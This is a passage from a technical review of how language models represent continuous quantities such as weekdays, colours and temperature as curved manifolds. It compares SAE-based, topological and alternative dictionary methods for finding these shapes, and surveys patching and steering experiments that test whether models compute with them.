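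This helps reconcile the result with the earlier success of cosine clustering. Engels and colleagues found their weekday groups through chains of neighbouring latents. A sample of three latents from a ring of seven can leave out the latents that connect the chain, and then no comparison of directions could reassemble the group. The result shows that two latents can share a manifold without having similar directions, but not that clustering a full dictionary by direction fails.

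Conditional co-activation succeeded, so the three latents for each manifold must have fired together fairly often, which fits dilution. If they had excluded one another, this measure would have been close to zero within each group. The test therefore leaves out the shattered case, where the Ising model should have the clearest advantage over simpler counts.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways to plot a group after finding it, using the top three latents for days and for colours. Projecting the model's activations onto the span of the decoder directions reproduced the continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the latents' own activations or the vectors decoded from them. The directions can therefore span the right subspace even when the activations of a few latents distort the positions of points in it.

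### What the method found in Llama

The researchers ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature, colours and political bias each formed a separate community with a coherent shape. The method also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing (the degree of measurement error and imprecision).

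The method found the three known manifolds without using their labels, so it can work on a real model. Bhalla and colleagues do not say how many communities they inspected or how many had no clear meaning, so the rate of false discoveries is unknown. A comparison with random groups of latents, like the one Levinson made for his simplexes, would help estimate that rate. The uncertainty manifold is best treated as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet tested whether Llama uses it.

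The researchers call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the firing statistics, and a grouping can be only as good as the tiling it is based on. They expect clear communities under capture and shattering, where nearly all the couplings in a group have the same sign, but not under dilution, which is where they place real SAEs. They describe the method as a workaround until better dictionaries exist, and Goodfire has announced that it is working on new designs for finding manifolds.

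### Testing a group for loops

Whichever method they use to find a group, researchers still have to decide whether its reconstructions have an interesting shape. Engels and colleagues inspected plots by eye, which is slow and can miss structure outside the first few principal components. Persistent homology, a method from topology, can search for loops automatically and in more dimensions.

The method links every pair of points within a distance r of each other and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked. As r grows, points around a ring eventually join into a loop, and at a larger r the triangles fill the hole. A loop that persists over a wide range of r probably reflects the shape of the data, while loops that appear over only a narrow range are usually noise. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* gives an example with 20 noisy points around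 a circle of radius one, where the loop appears at r = 0.85 and disappears at 1.79.

The post applied this idea to latents from a GPT-2 SAE. It grouped them into 1,000 clusters and decoded each cluster as Engels and colleagues had, but kept the first 20 principal components. It then gave each cluster two ring scores, which are high when one loop dominates. One score uses the loop's lifespan relative to the size of the point cloud, and the other uses the ratio of the distance at which the loop disappears to the distance at which it appears.

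The results were mostly negative. The search did not recover the rings of weekdays, months or years that Engels and colleagues had found. Several clusters had p-values of 0.005, but about five in 1,000 would reach that level by chance. One high-scoring cluster mostly contained the opening words of documents, many of them starting with "E", and had several small loops instead of a single large one.

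The post suggests that a sample of one million tokens was too small and that a ready-made SAE was a poor choice. The first explanation is more convincing, because Engels and colleagues also used a ready-made SAE for GPT-2. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against persistent homology itself, which was never applied to a clean weekday cluster.

Even with better data, a search for loops would miss open curves, such as one representing temperature. The ring scores are also designed for one dominant loop, so a torus, which has two, would score too low.

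Persistent homology could still help show whether a variable is continuous. On a ring, the loop appears at a distance equal to the widest gap between neighbouring points. Seven tight clumps on a circle of radius one form a loop only at r = 0.87, while a densely filled circle forms one almost immediately (author's arithmetic). The seven clumps would still get a fairly high ring score, so a search for continuous variables should report this distance separately from the score.

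### Latents that respond to a whole surface

The remaining approaches change the dictionary. A ReLU latent responds to one side of a flat boundary, so covering a circle takes several of them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced it with a quadratic latent, which multiplies two linear readings of the activation vector x:

z = (l · x)(r · x)

A weighted sum of such latents is again quadratic, and it can respond to a whole curved region. If v₁ and v₂ span the weekday plane and the circle has radius R, then

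(v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)² = R²cos²θ + R²sin²θ = R²

This combined latent has the same activation on every day of the week. Its activation indicates whether a weekday is present and how strongly, and the two projections v₁ · x and v₂ · x identify which day it is.

The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the entries of x instead of x itself. Qwen3-0.6B, the small language model in the main experiments, has 1,024 dimensions, which gives about a million products per token. An algebraic shortcut avoids writing them out when computing the error, but the computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents. The method also can't recover the overall sign of a vector, because x and −x have the same products.

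Dooms and Gauderis found groups by forcing the latents through a narrow linear layer and looking for latents that interacted strongly in it. They combined the top ten members of each group and plotted the inputs in the three most important dimensions of the result. Of about 50 candidates they inspected, roughly half had some nonlinear structure. They showed the most interesting ones, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The success rate is encouraging compared with the handful of shapes found in the clustering studies, but they judged "nonlinear structure" by eye.

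Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, formed the groups during training. Each composite latent is a sparse mixture of squared projections, and the number of directions it uses is learned. They argue that a composite of rank two, which uses two directions, can capture a circle and that one of rank three can capture a sphere.

This is true of the subspace but not of the full reconstruction. The products for a point on a circle include terms in cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which a latent with constant activation can't reproduce. Such a latent leaves half of the circle's squared size unexplained, and an exact reconstruction requires three quadratic latents (author's arithmetic).

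In tests on the even-numbered layers of a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, composites had a lower reconstruction error than latents limited to one direction, and unconstrained latents had the lowest error. More freedom should reduce the error even without manifolds. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composites well, but the unconstrained latents used many more, so the compact shapes depend on the constraint the researchers imposed.

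The individual units are no more stable than those of ordinary SAEs. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent. The overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar.

Finding a composite also doesn't show whether a quantity is continuous, because a single unit can hold either separate clusters or continuous variation. One latent for the United States contains small separate clusters around the tokens of "U.S.", while another places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

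### Blocks of directions

The block-sparse dictionaries in the synthetic tests switch several directions on or off together. Dalili and Mahdavi designed a version, SASA, to remove the incentive to tile. The encoder computes a few coordinates for each block and keeps the s blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. The loss has no sparsity penalty on the coordinates within a block.

A block with two directions can represent the weekday circle with the coordinates R cos θ and R sin θ. Either coordinate can be negative, and their combined length is R on every day. One active block therefore reconstructs the whole circle exactly, so splitting the circle among more blocks would not improve the reconstruction. An ordinary SAE needs two active latents at almost every point.

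Blocks must be wide enough for the largest feature, which would waste directions on simple concepts. SASA therefore penalizes the singular values of each block's combined encoder and decoder map, so that a block can shrink to the dimension of its feature. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that one sufficiently wide block can hold a feature and that, in their setting, every optimal solution recovers the feature's subspace.

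The proof concerns the best solution for the full distribution of data. Jerpelea and Ananthram found split shapes when they tested other block designs, which suggests that training may not reach that solution. A researcher also has to choose the maximum block width and the number of active blocks in advance.

### Building in a symmetry

For some quantities, we know an operation that changes their value. For example, rotating an image changes the orientation of every curve in it by the same angle. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used this fact to train a dictionary on one layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve neurons tile orientation.

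Gorton used 32 versions of each image, consisting of 16 rotations 22.5 degrees apart and their mirror images. The encoder receives the network's activations for the original image only, but the decoder must predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each latent therefore has 32 decoder directions, one per version. If a latent fires on a vertical curve, its decoder directions also represent how the network encodes that curve at the other angles.

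The latent still fires on only part of the circle of orientations, so the full set of latents still tiles it, but researchers can recognise the family more easily. Rotating the image corresponds to shifting the 32 blocks around, so Gorton compared two latents by shifting one in every allowed way and taking the highest cosine similarity. Two curve latents with different preferred orientations should match almost perfectly after the right shift, even if their directions for the original image are nearly perpendicular.

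In a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had proposed. A map of latents from an ordinary SAE showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less obvious. Gorton used plain cosine similarity for the ordinary SAE, so the two maps differed in both dictionary and similarity measure. Some of the cleaner separation in the first map may come from its measure, which is built to treat rotated copies as equivalent.

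The blocks also show each latent's symmetry. The decoder directions for a curve latent repeated only after a full turn, while those for a line latent repeated after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down.

The method requires 32 passes through the network for each image and a decoder 32 times as large. The researcher must also know the symmetry beforehand and be able to apply it to the input. Gorton suggests that changes of scale or hue could also be used for images. In text, replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" is a similar operation, but it works only for sentences that name a day, and it skips the values in between.

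### Points instead of directions

A different kind of dictionary stores points in activation space and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted average of a few of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Seven of these points, evenly spaced on a weekday circle of radius one, would reconstruct the circle as a heptagon, with an error of at most 0.10 (author's arithmetic).

This works well for a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues define these dictionaries as capturing a manifold when every active landmark lies close to the manifold and every point on the manifold has an active landmark nearby. If the landmarks are dense enough, linking neighboring landmarks recovers the manifold's topology, including its loops. When a dictionary covers several well-separated manifolds, the links also sort the landmarks into one group per manifold.

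The difficulty arises when several manifolds add up in the same activation vector. A landmark must then represent a combination, such as "Monday and red". No weighted average of this landmark and "Wednesday and blue" changes the day without also changing the colour.

Bhalla and colleagues prove this. Suppose that every data vector is the sum of a point on manifold A and a point on manifold B, that the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, and that every point of B is at least δ from the origin. If the landmarks cover the combined data to a precision of ε, each landmark lies at least δ − ε away from A, because its component in B's subspace has length at least δ − ε and the points of A have no component there. For two circles of radius one, an accurate dictionary therefore has no landmark near either circle.

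The number of landmarks also multiplies with each added circle. Covering two circles with seven positions each takes 49 landmarks, compared with 14 if the dictionary could cover each circle separately. Four circles take 2,401 instead of 28 (author's arithmetic). The proof assumes that both manifolds are always present, so a real dictionary could still place landmarks on the weekday circle for tokens where nothing else is active. Such tokens are probably rare in a language model.

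SpaDE, a point-based design that Bhalla and colleagues trained on the same Llama layer, explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while all their direction-based SAEs explained at least 84 per cent. The obstacle they proved may contribute to this gap, but they did not test this. A possible remedy is to give each manifold its own set of landmarks, with weights that sum to one within each set. The reconstruction would then be a sum of separate averages, so the day could change while the colour stayed the same. Bhalla and colleagues leave this design to future work.

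## Interventions: what the model computes with

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as rings but can't do simple arithmetic with them, so a clean curve in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model computes with it. Researchers test this by moving an activation vector to another point on the curve, running the rest of the model and checking how its answer changes.

### Calendar arithmetic

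Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They combined seven starting days with seven durations to make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months with twelve durations to make 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
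|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about seven weekday problems and twelve month problems right, so GPT-2 performs at chance. Mistral and Llama failed when the same kind of sum was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their skill seems tied to the calendar words.

Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were exactly one day early, and of its 19 wrong month answers, 17 were exactly one month early (author's count). A model that added angles imprecisely would often give a neighbouring day or month. Counting the starting day as day one would also make the answer one day early, and a model could do that even if it represented the weekdays as seven unrelated concepts. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a preference for certain answers.

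### Patching the circle

To change the starting day inside the model, Engels and colleagues first fitted a circular probe. Let x be the activation vector on the starting day's token, and let W be the matrix that gives its five leading principal components. The probe is a matrix P, fitted by least squares so that

PWx ≈ c(a), where c(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

and a numbers the days from 0 to 6. To replace day a with day a′, they substituted the vector

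x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(a′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the plane back into five components. (The paper prints x̄ in place of PWx̄, but only the projection has the right number of dimensions.) The new vector is average in every direction outside the plane. This removes any other trace of the old day at that token, and the only thing it takes from the new day is its label.

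They measured the effect as a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the answer that would be correct for the new day from the logit of the originally correct answer. The difference becomes negative when the model switches from the old answer to the new one, and at −2 the new answer is about seven times as likely as the old one.

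In the early layers of both models, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It also usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, but that comparison is less informative because the five-component patch left traces of the old day in the other dimensions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

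This patch could also work if the model represented the days as seven separate concepts, but the effect would probably be weaker. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and later layers read each direction separately, the patch would still give the new day an advantage over the old one, but on average only about a third of the advantage from replacing the whole vector (author's arithmetic). The nearly equal effects of the two interventions are therefore evidence for a shared plane, although later layers could amplify a small advantage.

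Engels and colleagues also placed Mistral's layer 5 activation at points off the circle, using 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. They recorded the model's top answer for each point and concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

This sweep doesn't settle whether Mistral uses the angle as a continuous variable, because seven linear detectors, each pointing at one day, would also divide the plane into seven wedges. Angles of 5 and 20 degrees are both closest to Monday, so the top answer can't show whether Mistral responds differently to them. Testing that would require the full set of output probabilities, or a task whose answers can fall between days.

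### The plane that the latents span

The circular probe used a plane fitted to the arithmetic prompts. The test most relevant to tiling instead used the plane that clustering had already found among Mistral's layer-8 latents. Activations from the arithmetic prompts also formed a circle in this plane. Engels and colleagues fitted a second probe within it to learn which angle belonged to which day, and repeated the patching. They then used both layer-8 probes on neighbouring layers without refitting them.

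| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Logit difference at layer 8 | Logit difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the five leading components of the prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Within the plane spanned by the latents | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, patching with the ordinary probe made the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one, compared with about 7 times for the latents' plane. At layer 6, patching with the ordinary probe left the two answers equally likely, as if it had erased the old day without writing a new one. Patching with the latents' plane still made the new answer about 10 times as likely as the old one (author's arithmetic).

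Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one, probably because it learned from more than a billion tokens of varied text, while the ordinary probe could exploit quirks of 49 similar prompts. The clustering identified the plane, but the second probe still needed labels to match angles in it to days.

The result is good evidence that Mistral uses the subspace spanned by this group of latents. It provides no evidence about the individual tiles, because the patch sets a point in the plane directly, without switching any latent on or off. Seven latents rotated by half a step, or two perpendicular latents, would span the same plane and give the same result.

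### A circle of answers

Patching shows where the starting day enters the calculation but not how Mistral adds the duration. Engels and colleagues studied the result of the addition at the final token. They used linear regression to remove everything that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone, then plotted what remained. At layer 25, the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer, which PCA alone had not revealed.

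They suggest that the model may use trigonometry. It could obtain the coordinates of the answer from products such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

where a and b are the angles of the starting day and the duration. Their tests of individual attention heads suggest that the MLPs do this work.

However, nobody intervened on the circle of answers, and it could have another origin. By layer 25, Mistral is computing which day name to output, and Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that day names form a circle whether or not the model has added any angles.

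### Moving along a curve

Bhalla and colleagues later moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the averages for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The output probabilities changed smoothly, as did the model's colour names for hex codes and its descriptions of temperature. This is only weak evidence for a continuous variable, especially for neighbouring days, because a straight line between them stays close to the circle.

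Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested longer moves in the same model. Their prompts asked for sums with weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in their known order.

A second curve runs through the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, each point consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other outputs combined. Llama assigns most of the probability outside the answer to the days next to it, so this curve is also a loop.

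Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

The high correlations are easier to obtain than they look. Distance along any curve grows with every step, so distances along two curves that pass through the same values in the same order will roughly agree even if the individual steps do not. In the weekday data from a small replication on Gemma 2 2B, the lengths of the seven steps correlate at only 0.47 between activations and outputs, but the distances between all 21 pairs of days correlate at 0.83 (author's arithmetic).

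In the replication, the researcher also looked for the ring in a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The latents gave a cleaner weekday circle than the raw activations. Much of this advantage disappeared once the researcher subtracted the average activation, which had made all the days look alike. The remaining advantage was that neighbouring days had positive cosine similarities and all other pairs had negative ones, as seven evenly spaced points on a circle would. The researcher did not steer the model with these latents, so the replication adds no causal evidence.

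Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced Llama's activation with 50 points along a path from one value to another. One path followed the curve, and the other was a straight line between the same endpoints:

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, for t from 0 to 1

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between non-neighbouring days, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens were more likely than any day.

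Each path's score measured how far its outputs were from the output curve. The distance between two probability distributions p and q was −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the distributions are identical.

They also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. If the two curves correspond, this search should recover the activation curve. The second pair of rows below shows how closely the recovered path and a straight line each matched the activation curve.

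| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straying of outputs, along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying of outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² with the activation curve, recovered path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² with the activation curve, straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Averaged over the four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight line as on the activation curve. The reverse search recovered a path that resembled the activation curve in three of the tasks, though less so for ages. This result is more surprising than the first, because many different activations could in principle give the same output.

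Wurgaft and colleagues describe the three kinds of path as shortest routes under different measures of distance. If a step counts as equally long in every direction of activation space, the shortest route is a straight line. If steps count as shorter where real activations are dense, it follows the activation curve. If a step's length depends on how much the output changes, the shortest route is the one the reverse search looks for.

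The ordered answers are partly expected from how the curve was built. It passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so Llama should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at those points even if the seven averages were unrelated. A fairer comparison would use short straight lines from each day to the next. A stricter test would leave Tuesday out when fitting the curve, then check whether Llama still answers "Tuesday" a third of the way from Monday to Thursday.

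Related studies find an advantage for curved paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the curve represents the mean of a distribution of numbers, from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from the target distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in small Llama and Phi models, curved steering helps most where the manifold bends most. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold from data without labels, but still evaluates paths against Wurgaft and colleagues' output curve.

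### Why one latent leaves the curve

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the same geometry explains why steering with single SAE latents has often been weak or brittle. If a latent covers one patch of a curved manifold, increasing its activation pushes the vector off the manifold instead of along it.

With the seven weekday latents on a circle of radius one, adding one unit of the Tuesday latent's decoder direction to Monday gives a vector that points midway between the two days but has a length of 1.80. Adding three units gives a length of 3.71 and an angle of 39 degrees from Monday. The angle never reaches Tuesday's 51 degrees, however much we add, because the Monday part is still there. To follow the circle, the Monday latent has to weaken as the Tuesday latent strengthens, with both at 0.55 halfway and only the Tuesday latent active at the end (author's arithmetic).

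The difference between the chord and the arc is clearer on longer moves. The arc from Monday to Thursday stays one unit from the centre, and two thirds of it lies closest to Tuesday or Wednesday. The chord's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, and 29 per cent of the chord lies closest to those two days (author's arithmetic). A model that used only the angle would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the chord, but quickly and from a weak signal.

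The jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw therefore suggest that the model does not simply place the days on a plain circle and read them by angle. The curve may bend into further dimensions, so that a straight line between two days misses the days in between. Jumps would also occur if each day were a separate concept with its own perpendicular direction, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would then contain half of each and nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday.

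Increasing one latent may do less harm if the model tolerates changes in intensity. On the cone that Engels and colleagues described, a more intense representation of a weekday lies further along the axis and further from it. If the decoder directions lie on the same cone, equal amounts of Monday and Tuesday give a point 10 per cent too close to the axis for its intensity, compared with 78 per cent for Monday and Thursday (author's arithmetic). Increasing a single latent might therefore work for a small step between days but fail for a large one.

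Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between pushing one tiling latent and moving along the curve in the same model. The straight lines in Wurgaft and colleagues' tests end at the average activation for a real value, whereas a push along one latent's decoder direction may end far from the curve. The factor of 2.8 is therefore not an estimate of how much worse single-latent steering is than moving along the curve, and the true factor could be higher or lower.

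### Smooth steering through separate values

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a quantity that is discrete by design. They assigned 25 arbitrary tokens to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a long sequence of tokens from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Earlier work had shown that a model given such a sequence arranges the tokens' activations like the grid. They fitted a surface to these activations, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the row but left the column almost unchanged. Straight-line steering again skipped squares.

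No token lies between two adjacent squares of this grid, just as no letter lies between C and D, yet steering along the fitted surface produced smooth, ordered changes. Such changes therefore cannot distinguish a continuous variable from a set of discrete values that the model has arranged by similarity.

Engels and colleagues considered defining multi-dimensional features by interventions instead of statistics. Under this definition, a feature is multi-dimensional if the smallest subspace where swapping two prompts' activations always changes the answer in the same way as swapping the whole vectors has more than one dimension. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts. The definition also would not test for continuity, because seven isolated points in a plane could satisfy it.

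One of Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments involves a continuous quantity whose intermediate values are meaningful, the position of a car. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video of a car driving in a valley, then changed the car's position in the network's internal representation. When they steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end.

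The frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the activation and output curves. The "output" probabilities for position are calculated from distances between the same activations, so the two curves are not independent. The network's own decoder produces the frames, which show that the network can use positions along the curve. However, the network is much simpler than a language model, and the experiment did not involve SAE latents.

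The language-model experiments in the same paper change an answer just before Llama outputs it, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave changing intermediate quantities to future work. Patching the starting weekday changes an intermediate quantity, but one with only seven possible values. Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a stronger case, because a single rotation lets an attention head compare character count with line width across the whole line.
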